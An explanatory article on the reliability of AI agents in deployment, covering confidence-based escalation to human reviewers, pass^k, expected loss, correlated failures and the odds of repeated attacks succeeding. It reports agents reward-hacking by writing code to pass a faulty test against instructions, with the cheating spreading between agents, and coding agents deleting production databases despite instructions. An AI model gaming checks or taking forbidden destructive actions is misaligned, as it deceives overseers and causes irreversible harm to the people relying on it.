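An employee who reviews every draft from an accurate agent spends most of the time on drafts that were already right. A company can avoid much of this work by reviewing only the doubtful cases. For the refund agent, this would work as follows:

1. The agent finishes a request, but no money moves yet.
2. It gives a signal of how likely its draft is to be right, such as a stated confidence of 85%.
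3. Software compares the signal with a threshold that the company chose in advance.
4. If the signal reaches the threshold, the refund goes out. Otherwise, the software escalates the request to an employee.

### How much the review adds

Let c be the share of cases that the software accepts, a the agent's success rate on those cases, and h the share of escalated cases that are right after review. Accepted cases contribute c × a to the overall success rate and escalated cases contribute (1 − c) × h, so:

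R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

The rate of released errors is 1 − R.

Suppose the software escalates 40% of refund requests, and employees get 90% of those right. The result then depends on which 40% it escalates:

| How the software chooses | Right among accepted cases (a) | Right overall (R) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 82% | 85.2% |
| With a fairly good signal | 94% | 92.4% |
| With a perfect signal, escalating every task the agent ever gets wrong | 100% | 96.0% |

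The fairly good signal escalates all of the hardest tasks, 60% of the middle group and 20% of the easy ones. In every row, pass@1 is 82% and employees review the same number of requests.

The agent's average success rate matters less than its success rate on accepted cases because the employee's result replaces the agent's on all the others. If b is the agent's own success rate on the escalated cases, pass@1 equals c·a + (1 − c)·b. Substituting this into the formula gives:

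R = pass@1 + (1 − c)(h − b)

Review therefore raises the success rate only if employees do better than the agent on the same cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports a simulation with an environmental AI system. The system was right on 93% of the cases it escalated, partly because it escalated cases where a miss would be expensive. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

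### Measuring how well a signal sorts cases

Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted cases that are wrong. Plotting the two at every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) explains. For example, suppose an agent finishes ten cases and the results, from most to least confident, are four right, one wrong, two right, one wrong, one right and one wrong.

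| Coverage | 40% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 0% | 20% | 14% | 25% | 30% |

A company that could tolerate errors in 15% of accepted cases would set the threshold to accept seven of the ten.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right case has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example, seven right and three wrong cases make 21 pairs, and the right case has the higher confidence in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower value means that the agent tends to be more confident when it is wrong (*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, 2026). AUROC depends only on how the cases rank by confidence, so an agent that always states a confidence between 95% and 99% can still have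 a high AUROC.

Some papers report the area under the risk–coverage curve instead. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that this area depends on the overall error rate as well as on how well confidence ranks the cases, so a more accurate agent can score better even if its confidence is less informative.

### Choosing a threshold and testing it on new cases

The most detailed test of this approach on agents is *READY or Not*, which compared 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. The audits come from *CliniCARE-Bench*, a benchmark that Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built from real hospital records. In one audit, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, answers "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous", and states its confidence.

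The researchers wanted each system, together with its reviewers, to be right on at least 76% of cases. They ran each agent once per case and saved the results. Escalation happens after the agent has finished, so they could try any threshold on the saved results without rerunning the agent.

The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On the development half, they looked for the threshold that needed the least review while reaching an estimated success rate of 81%, five points above the target. They then fixed that threshold and tested it on the held-out half. Nobody reviewed the escalated cases, so they assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right.

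The five-point margin and the second half guard against luck. If a tester tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, that threshold will often do worse on new cases. Across 16 systems and 31 targets, 46% of the chosen thresholds passed the held-out test without the margin, and 95% passed with it.

To pass, a system had to reach the target with a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that allows for a lucky sample. Claude Sonnet 5 shows how this works. The published figures imply that the software accepted 264 of its 375 held-out answers and that 221 of them, or 83.7%, were right. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at least 79.5%. The accepted cases made up 70.4% of the total, so the lower bound for the whole system is:

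0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.826

That is above 76%, so Sonnet 5 qualified. Replacing 0.90 with h, setting the total to 0.76 and solving for h gives the break-even review assumption, the lowest review success rate at which the system would still qualify. For Sonnet 5, it is 67.7%.

### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Here are the results for four of the systems at the 76% target. The "accuracy alone" and AUROC columns come from the development half, and the other columns come from the held-out half.

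| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Share reviewed | Estimated success | Lower bound | Break-even review success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None is enough |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were 0.3 points apart on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review to reach a combined success rate of 81% because its confidence was less informative. On the half of the development cases where each was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. The difference in review depends on the target. At 71%, the two needed almost the same amount (12.0% and 12.5%), although GPT-5.4 did not qualify. At 80%, they needed 41.6% and 59.2%.

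This comparison probably exaggerates the signal's effect. The researchers picked these two agents because they had similar accuracy and different AUROCs on the development half, and chance contributes to both the similarity and the difference. On the held-out half, the published breakdown by verdict implies that, working alone, Sonnet 5 was right on 75% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 69%. Each AUROC also has a standard error of about 0.03. The effect follows from the formula, but a buyer should not expect a gap this large between equally accurate agents.

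GLM-5.2 failed even though it was among the most accurate systems on the development half. Its threshold reached at least 81% there but only 76.2% on the held-out half. That was above the target, but the lower bound, 72.5%, was below it. Reviewers saw only 41 of the 375 cases, so even if they had made no mistakes, the lower bound would have been 73.6%. To qualify, GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points, which would have raised its share of reviewed cases to 32.0%.

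Gemini-3.1-Pro produced only five different confidence values, so there were few thresholds to choose from, and none reached 81% on the development half without sending every case to a person. Its 90% success rate is the rate assumed for the reviewers, and the researchers do not count it as a real deployment. The threshold chosen for the 71% target would have been good enough. It sent 33.6% of cases to review and had a lower bound of 80.8% on the held-out half. Switching to it after seeing that result would defeat the purpose of the held-out test, so the company would have to test it on fresh cases.

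No system could raise R above 90%, however many cases it escalated, because R is a weighted average of a and h, and fewer than 90% of accepted answers were right at every observed level of coverage. To reach a target of even 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people.

Comparing systems by the share of cases reviewed at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the development half, and Qwen had the better AUROC, but Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Many of Qwen's cases shared the same confidence value, so the software had to accept or escalate them together. The lowest threshold that met the requirement gave an estimated success rate of 87.4%, far above the target. Comparing systems at several targets avoids this problem.

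A 76% target is also modest. At Sonnet 5's estimated success rate of 85.6%, about 14 of every 100 results would still be wrong, and nobody would have looked at about 11 of those.

### Whether stated confidence is a useful signal

The AUROCs of the 16 systems ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, so even the best signal ranked a wrong answer above a right one in more than a quarter of pairs. In one case, the right answer was "not enough data" because a patient with liver disease had never had the test needed to settle the question, but 13 of the 16 systems answered "yes" or "no" with 78% to 100% confidence. The other three were right, but one stated a confidence of 50% and another 0%, so most thresholds would have escalated those two and accepted many of the wrong answers.

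Confidence has been even less informative in coding. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult software problems to three leading models from late 2025. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that each fix was right. The AUROCs of these estimates were between 0.51 and 0.58, so sending the fixes with low estimates to a person would have been only slightly better than choosing fixes at random.

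The estimates were also far too high, averaging 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex although only 35% of its fixes were right. Rescaling them almost eliminated this error but could not improve the AUROC because it didn't change the order of the cases. Asking the second agent to look for bugs raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 problems, these gains could be due to chance.

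A signal may identify hard tasks well without being able to distinguish good attempts at the same task from bad ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured both abilities for two small agents doing simulated household tasks. The AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.74 when comparing different tasks, but both were about 0.65 when comparing attempts at the same task. Comparing tasks is enough to decide which refund requests an employee should see, but choosing among five drafts for one request requires comparing attempts.

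Asking an agent how confident it is can also affect its work. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the researchers asked agents for more detailed reports of their uncertainty. A company should therefore measure the agent's success rate with the confidence question included.

Other signals can work as well as confidence. The Scale AI researchers also tried escalating every answer of "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous", along with low-confidence answers of "yes" or "no". On average this needed slightly less review, 48.9% of cases instead of 53.0%, because the agents were often wrong when they gave those answers. The researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Similarly, a shop whose agent makes most of its mistakes on partial refunds might escalate every partial refund.

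### How well people do on the escalated cases

The 90% review success rate is the weakest part of the study because it is an assumption. When the researchers lowered it to 80%, the share of cases needing review, averaged across all targets, rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. At the 76% target, nine of the 16 systems had to send every case to a person.

Treating h as a fixed number is also unrealistic, since it depends on which cases the software escalates. Suppose the refund agent's reviewers catch and correct 70% of wrong drafts and approve every right one. If the software escalates 40% of requests at random, 82% of the drafts the reviewers see are right, and h is 82% + 18% × 70%, or 94.6%. If it escalates the same share using the perfect signal, only 55% of those drafts are right, so h falls to 86.5% even though the reviewers are just as good. A company that measured h on random requests would therefore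 overestimate it. The perfect signal still gives a much lower released-error rate than random escalation, 5.4% compared with 13.0%, and matches the rate from reviewing every request.

Cases that are hard for an agent may also be hard for people. Chatrath and colleagues used three AI systems to produce the benchmark's reference answers and had clinicians check a sample. The clinicians agreed with the reference answer in all 46 cases where the three systems were unanimous, but in only 18 of the 24 where the systems split two to one. Two clinicians who judged the same 25 cases agreed with each other on 80% of them.

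Reviewers would have scored about 75% against the reference answers on cases like those 24. If they scored 75% on all escalated cases, ten of the 15 qualifying systems, including GPT-5.4, would no longer qualify, though Sonnet 5 still would. That rate is probably pessimistic because many escalated cases would be less contentious, but there is little evidence for 90% either.

The mix of escalated cases can affect people's accuracy too. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to judge whether galaxies were smooth, using images that a model had passed on to them. People classified 79% of the smooth galaxies correctly when a tenth of the images showed smooth galaxies, 72% when half did, and 62% when nine tenths did. This is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets. The researchers suspect that people begin to doubt themselves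 after giving the same answer many times in a row.

Escalation may also make some errors easier to catch, because reviewers see a higher share of wrong drafts and have more time for each case. The net effect is hard to predict, so a company should measure h on the cases its software would escalate, for example by planting errors in that queue.

### Limits of the clinical study

The study covers one kind of work, and the benchmark deliberately includes a high proportion of difficult cases. A hospital with an ordinary mix of cases could not assume that Sonnet 5 would need a person to review 29.6% of its cases. The 750 cases come from only 25 audit questions, and the systems' average accuracy ranged from 37% on the hardest question to 92% on the easiest. The lower bounds treat the cases as independent, so they give little information about how the agents would do on a new question. Two of the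 three models that produced the reference answers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also tested.

The amount of review also depends on how success is defined. When success also required the agent to avoid prohibited shortcuts, such as relying on a billing code alone, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. Under this stricter definition, Sonnet 5 needed review of 41.6% of cases to reach the 76% target and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%, a gap about half the original size.

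### Guaranteeing only the accepted answers

A company that does not know h can make a narrower claim about only the answers it releases without review. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) develops a method for systems in which one model drafts an answer, another scores it, and the first can revise it several times. The system releases the first draft whose score reaches the threshold, or sends the task to a person if none does within the allowed number of rounds.

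Before deployment, experts grade answers that the system would have released. The method tests every combination of threshold and maximum number of rounds, and approves those whose error rate is convincingly below the company's limit. It corrects for the number of combinations tested, so it does not need a separate held-out half. It then selects the approved combination that releases the most answers.

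On questions about financial reports, with the error rate limited to 5%, the share of tasks the system could release rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as the experts graded more answers. The error rate among released answers stayed around 1.2%. The system itself had not improved, so a lack of evidence caused much of the early reliance on people. Halving the gap between the error rate and the limit roughly quadruples the number of grades needed.

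Cho and Sun also prove that a stricter threshold does not always reduce errors when the agent can try again. Suppose the first draft is right and scores 0.85, while the second is wrong and scores 0.92. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would reject the right draft and then release the wrong one. A company therefore has to test each setting rather than assume that a stricter one is safer.

### Stepping in before the agent has finished

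Testing many thresholds on saved runs works only if the decision to escalate comes at the end. Suppose the refund agent can stop halfway to ask an employee whether the policy covers an opened item. The answer may change every later step, but a saved run records only what the agent did without that answer, so the company needs new runs, or a realistic simulation, for each threshold it wants to test.

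*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents this way, with a new set of runs at each threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the agent made 69% of its decisions without help, and 250 of those 251 decisions were valid. At 0.95, it made 44% without help. These figures are for individual decisions and would look worse for whole tasks. If 1 decision in 250 is invalid and a task takes ten decisions, about 4% of tasks will include an invalid one.

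Deciding when to step in is also difficult. Kaddour and colleagues asked for confidence estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each coding run. Confidence fell during 97% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% of those by GPT-5.2-Codex, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. For Claude, it fell slightly more in the successful runs. A company that called in a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted nearly every Claude run, including successful ones.

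## When the agent acts without review

If the refund agent pays customers as soon as it reaches a decision, nobody can discard a bad attempt, so the released-error rate is the full 18%. The company still has to work out how errors add up over weeks of work, and pass^k is the right measure for only part of that.

### Repeats of one request and a stream of different ones

The refund agent's pass^5 is 65%, but it serves five randomly chosen customers correctly only 37% of the time. Pass^5 is higher because it measures five attempts at the same request, so a request that starts easy stays easy. If the shop picks one request at random, there is a 60% chance that it is easy and the agent handles it correctly all five times. With five different customers, any of them may bring a harder request, and the chance that all five requests are easy is only 0.60^5, or 8%.

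Something similar holds for any agent. The average of p^k over tasks is never lower than the average of p raised to the power k, and for k above 1 the two are equal only if every task has the same success rate. A company that reads pass^k as the chance of getting through k different customers without a mistake will therefore usually be too optimistic. For the refund agent, the gap soon becomes very large:

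| k | One request k times, all right (pass^k) | k different requests, all right | Expected errors in k requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 65% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 60% | 2% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 60% | under 0.001% | 18 |

Pass^k suits cases where the same request recurs and the agent must handle every instance correctly. Suppose five customers bought the same faulty kettle, send the same complaint and are all entitled to a full refund. If the agent refunds four and refuses the fifth, the shop has treated customers with the same claim differently and may have to explain why. Pass^5 estimates how often all five get the refund they are owed. It does not measure equal treatment, because an agent that wrongly refuses all five treats them alike but scores zero.

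The company should base k on its own records. It can group past requests that call for the same decision, then count how many arrive before somebody would notice a mistake and correct the agent, for example between two audits. If a typical group has five requests, k is 5. If group sizes vary widely, the company can calculate pass^k for each size and weight the results by how common each size is. Benchmarks often use 3, 5 or 20 trials, which may not match the company's group sizes. For the refund agent, the choice of k hardly matters above 10, but an agent that is right 95% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 77% and a pass^20 of 36%.

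Many real requests are similar but not identical. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests this case by giving agents ten different instances of each type of office task. A command-line agent using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7% of instances but got all ten right for only 40.6% of task types. Command-line agents did best at well-specified entries, such as ordering from a catalogue, where they got all ten right for 69.4% of types. They never got all ten right in any category that required reading or calculating a displayed value. A company with similar results could let the agent place catalogue orders on its own and keep the other categories under review.

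### Expected failures, no failures and expected loss

Pass^k is poor at distinguishing between agents at high volumes. If an agent has some chance of failing each task, its pass^k falls toward zero as k grows. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000 repeats without a failure, and one that is right 99% of the time has an even smaller chance. Both are effectively zero, but the first agent makes about 10 mistakes and the second about 100, a difference that would matter to the company's customers and accountants.

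Three other quantities are available for a stream of N cases, each with failure probability q. If the live cases resemble the tested ones, q is 1 − pass@1.

- expected failures = N × q
- chance of no failures = (1 − q)^N
- expected loss = N × (q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + …)

In the last formula, q₁ is the chance of one kind of error on a single case, L₁ is the loss that error causes, and so on for the other kinds.

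The expected number of failures should be the deciding measure when errors cost roughly the same and the company can correct them. With 5,000 requests a month, the refund agent makes about 900 mistakes, and the shop needs to know whether it can find and correct that many.

When one failure would end the operation or destroy something irreplaceable, such as the only copy of the accounts, the chance of no failures should be the deciding measure, because later failures add little to the harm. For a 95% chance of completing 1,000 cases without a failure, the failure rate per case, q, can be at most about 0.005%. By the rule of three, it would take about 58,000 test cases without a failure to show that q is that low. Few companies can run such a test, so most have to prevent the fatal error by some other means.

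Expected loss should decide when errors differ greatly in cost. Suppose the refund agent's 18% of errors break down like this:

| Error | Chance per request | Cost | Expected loss per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund wrongly refused or slightly off | 12% | $10 | $1.20 |
| Refund to a customer who is not entitled to one | 5.9% | $60 | $3.54 |
| Refund with a misplaced decimal point | 0.1% | $5,000 | $5.00 |
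| All errors | 18% | | $9.74 |

The rarest error accounts for half the loss. If the developers halved the most common one, pass@1 would rise from 82% to 88%, but the company would save only 60 cents per request.

These sums also help to judge rules of thumb about autonomy. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, published by the same Princeton group as the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, states that for automated work "90% success with unpredictable 10% failures is unacceptable". That rule is too strict when a failure is a $10 mistake that the shop can easily reverse. It could also be too lenient, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time is still unacceptable if its failures include wiping a database.

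### Failures that come together

Whether errors are independent affects the chance of having no failures, but not the expected number of failures or the expected loss. Suppose two agents each handle 100 refund requests a day and get 1% of them wrong. The first makes its errors independently, so it has no errors on 37% of days and more than five on about one day in 1,900. The second is wrong only when the exchange-rate service returns a stale figure, which happens on one day in 100 and makes all 100 of that day's refunds wrong. It has no errors on the other 99% of days.

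Both agents average one error a day. Multiplying the individual success rates gives the correct share of error-free days for the first agent, but for the second it greatly understates that share and implies that a day with 100 errors will practically never occur. A shop that can correct ten refunds a day is safe with the first agent but not with the second.

Agents can also pass failures to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

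Agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could see its teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Given those rates, multiplying the agents' separate probabilities of cheating gives far too low an estimate of how often they all cheat. If four agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, all four would cheat in about 0.002% of cases. Suppose instead that they work one after another, the system accepts the first agent's cheat, and each of the other three then has a 94% chance of copying it. All four would then cheat in 0.07 × 0.94³, or 5.8%, of cases, which is more than 2,000 times as often.

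A checker can keep a wrong output from taking effect without fully stopping other agents from learning from it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, where the record carried no labels, 30% were cheating after three rounds, compared with 12% when honest agents had posted warnings about the faulty test.

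The size of the effect depends on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results do not show how often such a cascade would start in ordinary work. They do suggest that starting each case in a new session limits how far an error can spread. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems when they continued in the same conversation. Fresh agents that took over with only written notes cheated on 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

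Even a single agent can become less reliable in a long session. On *CHI-Bench*, the test of healthcare workflows, the best agent completed 28.0% of tasks when each task had its own session, but success dropped to 3.8% when agents had to do all the tasks in one session. A company that plans to keep one agent running all day should test it that way, because independent trials that each start from a clean database cannot show whether errors will cluster on one day. It should also record errors per day, not only per request.

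### How consistent agents were in 2026

In recent benchmarks, agents succeed once much more often than they succeed repeatedly, though the size of the gap varies with the type of work. The last column of the table shows what the result would be if all tasks were equally hard and the trials were independent.

| Agent and work | Single trials | All k right | k | If every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
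| Claude Opus 4.6, healthcare workflows | 28.0% | 18.7% | 3 | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol, business workflows | 61.3% | 40.0% | 3 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, types of office task | 78.7% | 40.6% | 10 | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, customer service and office tasks | 58.3% | 46.9% | 20 | 0.002% |

The GPT-6 Sol figures come from *BizAgentBench* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra from Li and colleagues. In every row the agent does much better than it would if all tasks were equally difficult, so a company could prevent many of the errors by not giving the agent tasks it regularly fails.

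An agent's consistency can vary widely between departments. On *CHI-Bench*, the agent in the first row succeeded in 41.3% of single trials when it reviewed requests for an insurer, and it succeeded in all three trials on 40.0% of tasks. When it managed patients' care, which includes conversations with simulated patients, it succeeded in 24.0% of single trials but in all three on only 4.0% of tasks. Each department had only 25 tasks, so 4.0% is one task, but the overall average of 18.7% still describes neither kind of work.

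The figure for GPT-6 Astra is too high because Li and colleagues used the shortcut of raising the observed success rate to the power of k. For GPT-5.2, they report a pass^20 of 11.75%, but the model succeeded in all 20 trials on only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%. The ranking is still informative. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but a pass^20 of 17.6%.

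On *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), where agents complete long chains of requests to other software, the strongest models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points between pass@1 and pass^5, while GPT-5.4 mini lost 26.3. All the models scored between 85% and 92% on pass@5, but their pass^5 scores ranged from 42% to 86%. The cheapest of these models might be a reasonable choice for a company that can resample freely, but it would be much less reliable for one whose agent acts at once. The gap is still wide in coding, where *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that scores fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3.

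### What the Princeton study found

Most benchmarks measure only whether an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy. The latest version of their study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

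Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail and asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that structured work makes consistent behaviour easier, which would also fit the strong results on APIFlow-Bench.

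Outcome consistency for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. All 15 models had low outcome consistency. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Part of the reason may be that a model that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent.

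The refund agent's true score on this scale is 0.71, but estimates from five runs per task would average 0.77. With so few runs, chance often makes an inconsistent agent look consistent, and even an agent that succeeds exactly half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. The measure helps diagnose an agent, but pass@1 and pass^k are better for deciding whether to let it act alone because they do not reward consistent failure.

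The findings on confidence matter because an agent without a reviewer could still decline a case it expects to get wrong. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, has improved noticeably. If a well-calibrated agent states 80% confidence on a group of tasks, it gets about 80% of them right. Discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to successes than to failures, is measured with AUROC. It generally improved on the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. An agent that reports 82% confidence on every refund and gets 82% of them right is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence scores can't help it choose which requests to decline.

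The study is a limited guide to deployment because it tested only one agent harness per benchmark and only 26 airline tasks. The researchers also warn that results at temperature zero may overstate how reliable models are at the settings where they are most accurate.

### Time horizons and the reliability they assume

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times human experts on software tasks, usually runs each agent six times per task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it is 80%.

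A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. It then corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the corrected 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

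For work without review, the 80% horizon is the more relevant of the two, but it still allows one failure in five, a slightly higher rate than the refund agent's. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Measurement has remained difficult with newer models. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

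An agent's 50% time horizon doesn't determine its pass^k. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. As k grows, its pass^k on those tasks would approach about one third. An agent with an even chance on every task would also succeed about half the time, but its pass^k would approach zero.

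Difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models. A small change in success rate can therefore shift an 80% horizon in that range by a large amount.

Real work is harder for agents than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons inferred from benchmark scores with horizons from OpenAI's and Google's data on the use of AI inside their own companies. For the same models, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the inferred horizons are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements. But METR also describes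 its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, so before a company uses a horizon to decide which jobs an agent may do alone, it should test the agent on those jobs.

### Limits on what one action can do

A success rate can also miss damage an agent does while reaching the right result. *BizAgentBench* therefore checks separately whether the agent reached the goal, followed the required process and left protected things alone. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 64.0%, but broke a process or protection rule in 2 of 50 runs. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer records, includes 165 tasks with actions that the agent must not take. Agents avoided every forbidden action on 84.8% to 95.2% of these tasks, depending on the model.

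Rabanser and colleagues score safety as 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. They keep this score out of their reliability average because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe, and they treat any decline in the score as breaking a hard limit.

An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-severity violation on 1%. A company should therefore also look at the frequency and severity figures, which the researchers report separately. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. High-severity violations were so rare that 26 tasks with five runs each are too few to estimate their rate.

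Two database deletions show what can happen when an agent acts without review. In July 2025, an AI assistant from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade it. Rabanser and colleagues cite this incident as an example of a capable agent failing in use. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

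PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The hosting provider, Railway, allowed a single request to erase a storage volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, and the agent's credentials gave it access beyond the test environment it was working in. The incident ended well because of Railway, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026). PocketOS was fortunate that Railway could help, since testing the agent would not have shown whether the provider could.

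A higher success rate would have made either deletion less likely on a given day, but no less damaging. A severity limit reduces the damage. The Replit case suggests that an instruction is not enough, so the limit has to be in software that the agent cannot override. PocketOS would have lost far less if the agent's credentials had covered only the test environment, if deleting a volume had required a person's confirmation, or if the agent had been unable to reach the backups.

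For the refund agent, the payment system could block any automatic refund above $200 and send it to an employee. If that caps the loss from a misplaced decimal point at $200, the expected loss falls from $9.74 to $4.94 per request, even though the agent is no more accurate. The shop also needs a limit on each day's total refunds. If a stale exchange rate causes 100 wrong refunds of $60 each, each is below the $200 limit, but together they cost $6,000.

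## When an attacker can keep trying

The refund agent is wrong on 18% of ordinary requests, but some people will try to get money they aren't owed. If the first message fails, they can send another, and one success is enough. The shop therefore needs to know how likely the agent is to resist every attempt.

### Resisting every time and succeeding once

If the agent resists each independent attempt with probability r, it resists all k with probability r^k. For the shop, this is pass^k with resisting counted as success. The attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − r^k, which is pass@k with a successful attack counted as success. Pass@k overstates the reliability of an agent that acts alone on ordinary work, but it is the strict test when it counts successful attacks.

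Anyone reporting such a figure has to specify whether it counts the agent's successes or the attacker's. If half of all attacks work, the agent has a 99.9% chance of resisting at least one of ten, but the attacker has the same chance of succeeding at least once.

Even a small chance of success per attempt adds up quickly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 (1 − 0.99^100), and 95% in 300.

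### Differences between targets and between attacks

Those figures assume that every target is equally vulnerable. A target here is one agent in one situation, with its own tools and instructions. The table shows three sets of targets, each with an average success rate of 1% for a single attempt.

| Targets | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt works 1% of the time on every target | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
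| 2% of the time on half of them, never on the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% |
| 50% of the time on 2% of them, never on the rest | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

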